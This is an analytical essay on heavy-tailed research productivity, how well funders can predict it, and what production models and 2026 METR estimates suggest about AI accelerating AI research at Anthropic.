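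Betting on a few people can also mean giving each of them more money, but Shockley's model doesn't cover how output changes with funding. Suppose a funder has 100 candidates and enough money for 100 small grants, and that each person's output grows with the square root of their funding. Ten grants of ten times the size would multiply each recipient's output by √10, or about 3.2. With a correlation of 0.5, the chosen ten would average 2.6 times the output of the average candidate on equal funding, so together they would produce 10 × 2.6 × 3.2, or about 82 units, while funding everyone would produce 100. With perfect foresight, the ten would produce about 155. On these assumptions, funding only ten people produces more than funding everyone equally only if the correlation exceeds about 0.64, and giving everyone something but the most promising people more would produce more than either plan.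 The case for choosing a few is stronger if a grant has to cover a full salary to be of any use.

A funder may not know how good its forecasts are. 80,000 Hours advises people who are unsure whether a tail is heavy or thin to guess heavy. Daniel and Todd are more cautious and say uncertainty should move a funder only part of the way toward that guess. If a funder thinks its forecasts are equally likely to have a correlation of 0.5 or to be worthless, it should expect the researchers it ranks in the top tenth to produce 1.8 times the average output, halfway between 2.6 and 1.

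### How well can anyone predict research success?

The best evidence is a model that Sinatra and colleagues fitted to physicists' careers. It treats the citations a paper receives in its first ten years as Q × p. Q is an ability factor that stays constant throughout a scientist's career, and p is luck, drawn afresh for each paper from the same distribution for everyone. The data ruled out a simpler model in which all scientists had the same Q.

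Luck varies much more than ability in this model. One paper in a hundred has at least 9.4 times the median luck, while one scientist in a hundred has at least 2.9 times the median ability. Ability therefore accounts for only about 18% of the variance in the logarithm of a single paper's citations. Over a long career, luck mostly averages out, so differences in ability show clearly in total citations.

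Daniel and Todd call the ability factor heavy-tailed and treat this as direct evidence that ex-ante performance can be heavy-tailed. This looks overstated given their own table, in which the top 1% of scientists hold 3.1% of the total ability factor, again less than the top 1% of cooks' share of output. A funder who knew every scientist's ability factor exactly and chose the top tenth would get about 2.1 times the average number of citations per paper. Differences in how much people publish add to this, and the top tenth of scientists receive 34% of all citations, but nobody knows those totals in advance.

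Forecasts based on Q beat chance by a wide margin but still miss often. Sinatra and colleagues estimated Q from scientists' first 20 papers and used it to predict their h-index, the largest number h such that a scientist has h papers with at least h citations each. Among scientists who went on to publish more than 70 papers, about 40% had an h-index more than two standard deviations from the prediction. Estimates of Q from the first 6, 10 or 15 years of a career predicted Nobel prizes better than total citations did. Predictions based on the number of papers were barely better than chance, which weakens the case for choosing researchers by Shockley's measure.

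A funder couldn't have used most of these forecasts in time, because an estimate based on six years of work requires another ten years of citations. The sample also contains only long careers, so it can't help a funder predict which young researchers will quit. Liu and colleagues (2018) later found that scientists have hot streaks, short periods of better work that can begin at any point in a career. If so, ability isn't constant, and a funder can easily mistake an early streak for lasting talent.

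Scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, are a much earlier signal. Agarwal and Gaulé (2018) found that each extra point, out of 42, was associated with 2.6% more mathematics publications and 4.5% more citations. The relationship was almost as strong among contestants who competed in the same year and later took doctorates at the same university, so access to better universities can't explain most of it. A gold medallist was about a hundred times as likely to win a Fields Medal, the most prestigious award in mathematics, as a PhD graduate of a top-ten programme.

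These are impressive results for a school exam, but the percentages compound slowly. Ten extra points multiply expected publications by about 1.3 and citations by about 1.6. If scores have a standard deviation of ten points, the top tenth of contestants should receive about twice the average number of citations. The Fields Medal comparison sounds more dramatic because the starting probability is so small. At most four people win the medal every four years, so nearly all gold medallists never win one. The study also compares people who were already among the best in their countries, so it provides little evidence about choosing from a broader pool.

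General mental ability is a more widely applicable predictor, but psychologists disagree about how well it predicts job performance. Daniel and Todd cite two meta-analyses that put the correlation at 0.51 and 0.22, a difference that comes from how they corrected the data. If these correlations applied to log research output with σ = 1.26, the top tenth by test score would produce 2.6 or 1.6 times the average output, respectively. Test scores would probably separate candidates for research jobs less well, because these candidates have usually been through several rounds of academic selection already.

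### Does the argument carry over to AI safety?

A funder of AI safety research wants to reduce the risk from AI rather than produce papers or citations, and the field has no agreed measure of how much a given researcher has contributed to that. Suppose a funder's forecast correlates 0.5 with log citations, log citations correlate 0.5 with log impact, and the forecast contains no other information about impact. The forecast then correlates only 0.25 with log impact, and choosing the top tenth of researchers by forecast yields 1.7 times the average impact if σ is still 1.26 for log impact. Citations may also exaggerate differences between researchers, because people tend to cite the best-known paper on a subject even when another is nearly as good. A researcher who publishes a result a week before someone else gets most of the credit, even though the field would have had the result a week later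 anyway.

Impact could also be more unequal than citations. Some alignment work matters only if a leading AI company adopts it, so adoption becomes another factor in the product. A researcher who starts a new line of work may also have influence that citation counts miss. If the log spread of impact were 2, the same weak forecast would yield 2.2 times the average impact. The value of 2 is a reasonable guess about a new field rather than a measurement.

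Safety research can also do harm. A technique meant to make a model easier to control may make it more capable, and a company may release a dangerous system because it passed a flawed test. Shockley's model can't represent this harm, because a product of positive abilities is never negative. Daniel and Todd list the size of negative impacts as an open question and note that harmful events such as wars and earthquakes can be heavy-tailed too. If ability increases the size of a researcher's effect but doesn't affect whether it is good or bad, choosing people with 2.6 times the average ability multiplies both the harm and the good by 2.6. Selection then helps only if the work does more good than harm, so a funder has to judge the research plan as well as the person.

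Some evidence suggests that outsiders can judge plans. Inventors in Canada could pay an assistance programme to assess their ideas, and many went ahead even after a poor rating. Fifty-five percent of the inventions with the highest rating succeeded commercially, and none with the lowest rating did. But commercial success is much easier to recognise than a reduction in risk from AI, and measuring only whether an invention succeeded can't show whether the assessors could pick out the very largest successes.

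A researcher's performance may depend on colleagues, which makes it harder to choose individuals to fund. Daniel and Todd cite Boris Groysberg's book *Chasing Stars*, which argues that a worker's surroundings matter more to performance than people commonly assume. A researcher who did outstanding work at a large laboratory may do ordinary work alone on a grant. Defenders of concentrated funding can reply that Kremer's O-ring theory favours putting able people together, but that supports betting on a few strong teams rather than on a few stars wherever they work.

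Through cumulative advantage, funding a researcher can also create the evidence that seems to justify choosing them. If two applicants are equally able, but the one who gets a grant increases their output by 10% a year more than the other, the funded researcher produces 2.6 times as much after ten years. That is the same advantage that a forecast with a correlation of 0.5 would have given. The funder would conclude that it had chosen well, even though the grant caused the extra output and the rejected applicant might have done as well with it.

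The Canadian ratings could be checked because people with bad ratings went ahead anyway. AI safety funders could get similar evidence by tracking rejected applicants, or by choosing at random among those near the cutoff. They could also start with many modest grants and increase them as evidence comes in. In Sinatra's model, the correlation between citations and the author's ability, on a logarithmic scale, is about 0.43 for one paper, 0.64 for three and 0.90 for twenty. Safety funders can't wait ten years for citations, so they would need quicker judgements of finished work, but it is still unknown how well those judgements track impact.

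## What does the model imply about automating AI research?

AI companies can now add research labour by giving part of the work to AI systems instead of hiring people. Shockley's formula seems to support two opposite predictions about how this will affect output. The first is that moderate improvements will compound. If AI makes a researcher 50% better at four of the eight abilities, output rises by 1.5⁴, or about fivefold. But Gwern's *Leaky Pipelines* uses the same arithmetic to argue that if a laboratory optimises several stages, the rest become "a severe bottleneck".

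Gwern's page doesn't mention AI. Forecasters who have tried to calculate how much AI speeds up AI research mostly use economists' production formulas, which resemble Shockley's but differ in ways that matter here.

### When does a product have a bottleneck?

A pure product has no bottleneck, because doubling any factor doubles output, however bad the other factors are. This leads to absurd results for a system with very uneven abilities. Suppose Shockley's σ of 1.26 comes from eight independent abilities, and an AI system matches the 99th percentile of researchers in seven of them. Together, those seven multiply its output by about 1,400 relative to the median researcher. The system could then be 1,400 times worse than the median at the eighth ability, choosing problems, and still produce as much as the median researcher. The formula may work for people, who differ by modest amounts in each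 ability, but it can't be trusted for differences this large.

Bottlenecks appear once the factors have ceilings. Suppose a project has to pass eight stages and has a 50% chance of passing each, so one project in 256 succeeds. If AI makes four of the stages certain, one in 16 succeeds. Output is then 16 times higher, and more work on those four stages can't raise it further. Improving the other stages becomes more valuable, much as in Kremer's O-ring theory. Making one of them certain would have added one success per 256 projects before AI improved the first four, and would now add one per 16.

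Time gives a tighter limit. Amdahl's law, which the computer engineer Gene Amdahl proposed in 1967 for machines with several processors, covers jobs in which only some of the tasks get faster. If those tasks used to take a share p of the time and now run s times as fast, the whole job runs

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast. If four stages take half the working time, making them ten times faster speeds up the whole job by 1.8 times, and making them instant speeds it up by 2. A tenfold speed-up requires accelerating at least 90% of the work.

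Automating the same four stages can therefore multiply research output by 16 if AI raises their success rates, but only by 2 if it just saves time on them. Faster coding mainly saves time, while choosing better experiments raises the success rate.

Economists often model output with a Cobb–Douglas function. If C is the amount of code a researcher produces and O is the amount of everything else, research output is C^β × O^(1−β). More code always increases output, but with β = 0.5, doubling the code alone multiplies output by only √2, or about 1.4. In Shockley's formula, every factor has an exponent of one, so returns to a single factor never diminish.

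### How far would copying the best researcher go?

A laboratory could run thousands of copies of an outstanding AI researcher, which it can't do with an outstanding person. With σ = 1.26, a researcher at the 99th percentile publishes about 19 times as much as the median researcher and 8.5 times as much as the average one. If every copy published at that rate, replacing a typical staff with copies would multiply output per head by 8.5. With the σ of 0.57 found among scientists with long careers, it would multiply output per head by 3.2.

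A software copy of a researcher would reproduce their ability but not their luck, and a researcher's record reflects both. If lasting ability accounts for half of the variance in log output, copies of someone with a 99th-percentile record would average about 3.6 times the mean output, not the 8.5 times in the original record.

An AI system could also be good at more things at once than almost any person is. One that reached the 90th percentile in each of eight independent abilities would produce 96 times as much as the median researcher, though none of its individual scores would be remarkable. If the abilities have a correlation of 0.3, the figure drops to 13, because less variation in each ability is then enough to produce the same overall inequality in output.

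All of this assumes that each copy finds something different to do. Suppose there are 50 promising ideas and each copy picks one at random. Ten copies would cover about nine of the ideas, a hundred would cover 43, and a thousand would cover all 50, so the last 900 copies would add only seven ideas. Copies that coordinate would waste less effort, but they would run out of ideas sooner. Shockley counted papers, which a laboratory can always write more of, but it gains nothing by discovering the same training method twice.

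### Who chooses what to work on?

In *Dwarkesh Patel Interview* (August 2024), Gwern Branwen predicted that companies would automate from the bottom up. A human executive like Steve Jobs would supply the long-term vision, while AI workers carried out the plans and brought back proposals for the executive to accept or reject. Gwern thought such companies should outcompete ones run entirely by AI, which would keep making short-sighted choices that looked justifiable at the time. He expected the last part of his own job to remain would be choosing between essays that AI had written for him. He was describing judgment in general and didn't derive the prediction from Shockley's model.

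In research, this kind of judgment is called research taste, the skill of choosing which problems and experiments are worth pursuing. Taste becomes more valuable when proposals are easier to produce, just as a funder with better forecasts gains more from extra applicants. Suppose AI supplies ten times as many proposals, and their value is as unequal as the output of Shockley's researchers. A manager with perfect taste who used to accept the best 10% can now accept the best 1%, which nearly triples the average value of the accepted proposals. If the manager's ratings have a correlation of 0.5 with the logarithm of a proposal's value, the average rises by a factor of about 1.7. If the manager has no taste, it doesn't rise at all.

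The benefits of taste and volume therefore multiply, as in Shockley's model, until the manager runs out of time. If reading proposals used to take 5% of the effort on a project and a human still has to do it at the old speed, the company can't become more than 20 times faster.

The gains from better taste are limited too. Suppose a company has enough computing power for a fixed number of experiments, one in ten of them works, and each success is equally useful. Perfect taste would then multiply its discoveries by ten. To go further, the company would need experiments that use less computing power, more valuable experiments, or more chips.

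### The slow corporation

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland argue that full automation would still speed up research a great deal. Their essay, published by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, compares three imaginary companies with the same total computing power.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
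| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | All at today's median | Today's mixture | All world-class |

Greenblatt and Lifland guess that SlowCorp would improve algorithms at most a tenth as fast as NormalCorp. AutomatedCorp has 200,000 AI copies of the best human researchers, each working 50 times as fast as a person. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is at least as large as the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, so they expect it to multiply progress at least tenfold, with a best guess of twentyfold. They argue that anyone who thinks SlowCorp would be much slower than NormalCorp, but AutomatedCorp barely faster, has to explain why today's companies happen to be at the point where extra labour stops helping.

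Their estimate already includes steep diminishing returns. They count AutomatedCorp's fiftyfold larger staff as only about 3.2 times as much labour, because large groups duplicate work and spend time coordinating. Multiplying by the fiftyfold speed gives about 160 times as much labour, before counting its higher quality. If that labour produces twentyfold progress, the exponent on labour is at most 0.59, far below Shockley's exponent of one. They also assume that the copies think differently enough from one another to find the best ideas.

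The most serious objection is that experiments need computing power, and AutomatedCorp has no more of it than NormalCorp. Greenblatt and Lifland compare this to growing wheat with land and water. A farmer who loses 99% of the water loses most of the crop, but a hundred times more water on the same land barely helps. If companies already balance their spending on staff and chips, SlowCorp's troubles may be weak evidence of how much AutomatedCorp would gain.

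They reply that the computing power used in AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, and that both computing power and research labour still matter. Companies also can't hire people who work much faster or better at any salary, so there is little reason to think they already have as much research labour as they could use.

The growth in computing power is weaker evidence than it seems because experiments have also grown. For example, researchers can't use a model too weak to ever reach a right answer to test whether rewarding right answers improves reasoning. If many ideas have to be tested near the size of the best current models, the scarce input is the number of large experiments, which has grown much less than total computing power. A company could partly avoid this limit by aiming for a smaller model and running many experiments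 at nearly that model's size. It would give up some capability at first but learn faster.

SlowCorp also looks especially weak because it has a week to use methods designed for a year. A company that had always worked under those limits would have built different tools. Greenblatt and Lifland acknowledge that the step from a year to a week is probably harsher than the step from 50 years to one, which is a reason to give less weight to their tenfold figure.

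Greenblatt and Lifland's comparison includes taste as part of the quality of staff. SlowCorp loses its best people, whereas AutomatedCorp gets many more people as good as NormalCorp's best. If progress depends on a few people who choose the direction, SlowCorp's loss would hurt more than AutomatedCorp's gain would help. Greenblatt and Lifland accept that this asymmetry is possible. Depending on so few people would also limit the value of copying, because a company with one excellent director of research may not benefit much from a thousand more.

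### What Anthropic's code shows

Anthropic has reported that its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, used the Cobb–Douglas formula to calculate the effect on research output. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI doesn't speed up the rest of their work, the formula gives √8, or about 2.8, times as much research per person.

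Kwa also used the eightfold increase in code to test for a strict bottleneck, in which every piece of research needs code and other work in fixed proportions. Researchers who spend half their day coding could at most double their time on other work, even if coding became instant. They would then need at most twice as much code, so an eightfold increase shouldn't happen. Weaker bottlenecks are possible, but only if AI makes coding much faster. Kwa considers them implausible at the point where AI would have to make coding 23 times faster while researchers cut their coding time from half their day to 17% of it.

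This argument assumes that researchers write code only when it advances their research. Once code takes almost no effort to produce, they have little reason to write only what they need. Kwa gives examples from METR of code that people wouldn't have written by hand, such as a tool that draws a diagram of all the tasks in a project. So a strict bottleneck could still exist even if researchers produce eight times as much code, provided much of that code makes little difference.

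AI may also use more lines to do the same job. In an earlier METR experiment, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI. Kwa takes a middle value of 1.83, which reduces the eightfold increase to 4.4. A version of the model that separates important from unimportant code then gives 1.8 to 2.1 times as much research. Kwa's overall estimate is about 2.5 times, though others at METR disagree with it.

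Self-reports show a similar gap between activity and value. In a survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. Both kinds of formula can explain this. If AI triples the speed of half of someone's work, Amdahl's law gives a gain of 1.5 times and Cobb–Douglas gives 1.7. Self-reports can also be badly wrong. Kwa notes that open-source developers in METR's earlier experiment believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower, partly because they had little experience with it.

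Anthropic's account of its gains supports the bottleneck Gwern describes. According to Kwa, Anthropic said in April 2026 that the acceleration was mainly in engineering, not in research judgment, and that the effect on its overall progress was well short of a doubling.

### Has research itself sped up?

By November the estimate was higher. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct test so far, because it estimates how fast models improve rather than how much code people write. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use.

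METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their rate from March 2024 to October 2025. On Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, the rate was 1.9 times as high, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training wasn't the cause.

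A doubling is much less than the eightfold increase in code, but more than some specialists expected. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Greenblatt himself had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. If research were a fixed list of tasks, as in Amdahl's law, a doubling would mean that AI had accelerated tasks that used to take at least half of the total time.

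Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that researchers must have sped up far more than model progress did. Models improve through better algorithms and larger training runs, and training runs were growing no faster than before. If each had supplied half of the old rate of progress, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to double the total, since 0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. Cotra uses a range of two to three times. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing power for experiments doesn't rise, labour has to increase four to nine times, the square of that range.

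Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so keeping up the faster pace takes more and more labour. Cotra therefore puts the current gain at perhaps tenfold. She compares this to every researcher doing ten days of work each day, which is worth much more than ten times as many staff. Anthropic employees have informally reported a gain of about twelvefold. These reports provide some independent support, but the tenfold figure can't confirm the formula, because Cotra used the formula to derive it.

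Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the assumption about experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power for training, but a company whose researchers become faster has a strong incentive to give them more computing power for experiments too. Tadepalli uses a formula from Greenblatt in which progress in software is proportional to

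labour^0.55 × computing power for experiments^0.45.

Doubling progress takes 3.5 times as much labour if computing power stays the same, but only twice as much if computing power also doubles. On Tadepalli's accounting, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. Arguably, AI still caused part of the remainder if Anthropic bought the extra computing power because AI had made its researchers faster. In that case, however, a company that couldn't get the chips would gain much less from the same AI.

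The same formula lets us compare the code with the benchmarks. Multiplying research labour by Kwa's figure of 2.8 would make software progress about 1.8 times as fast (2.8^0.55). If software supplied half of the old rate of progress, the models would improve about 1.4 times as fast overall. This is below METR's main estimate but equal to the one that includes other developers' models. The gap may come from AI's help with work other than coding, from extra computing power for experiments or from the uncertainty in both estimates.

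The evidence from Anthropic therefore fits a product with exponents below one better than it fits either Shockley's pure product or a strict bottleneck, because large gains in some parts of the work have produced smaller but real gains in the whole. The evidence doesn't yet show what happens when AI takes over the remaining parts. Bot Mutiny reports METR's finding that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers saw early signs that it might soon.

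*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Lorica cautions that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, where taste matters least. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including details of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check which stages of the work are still slow.
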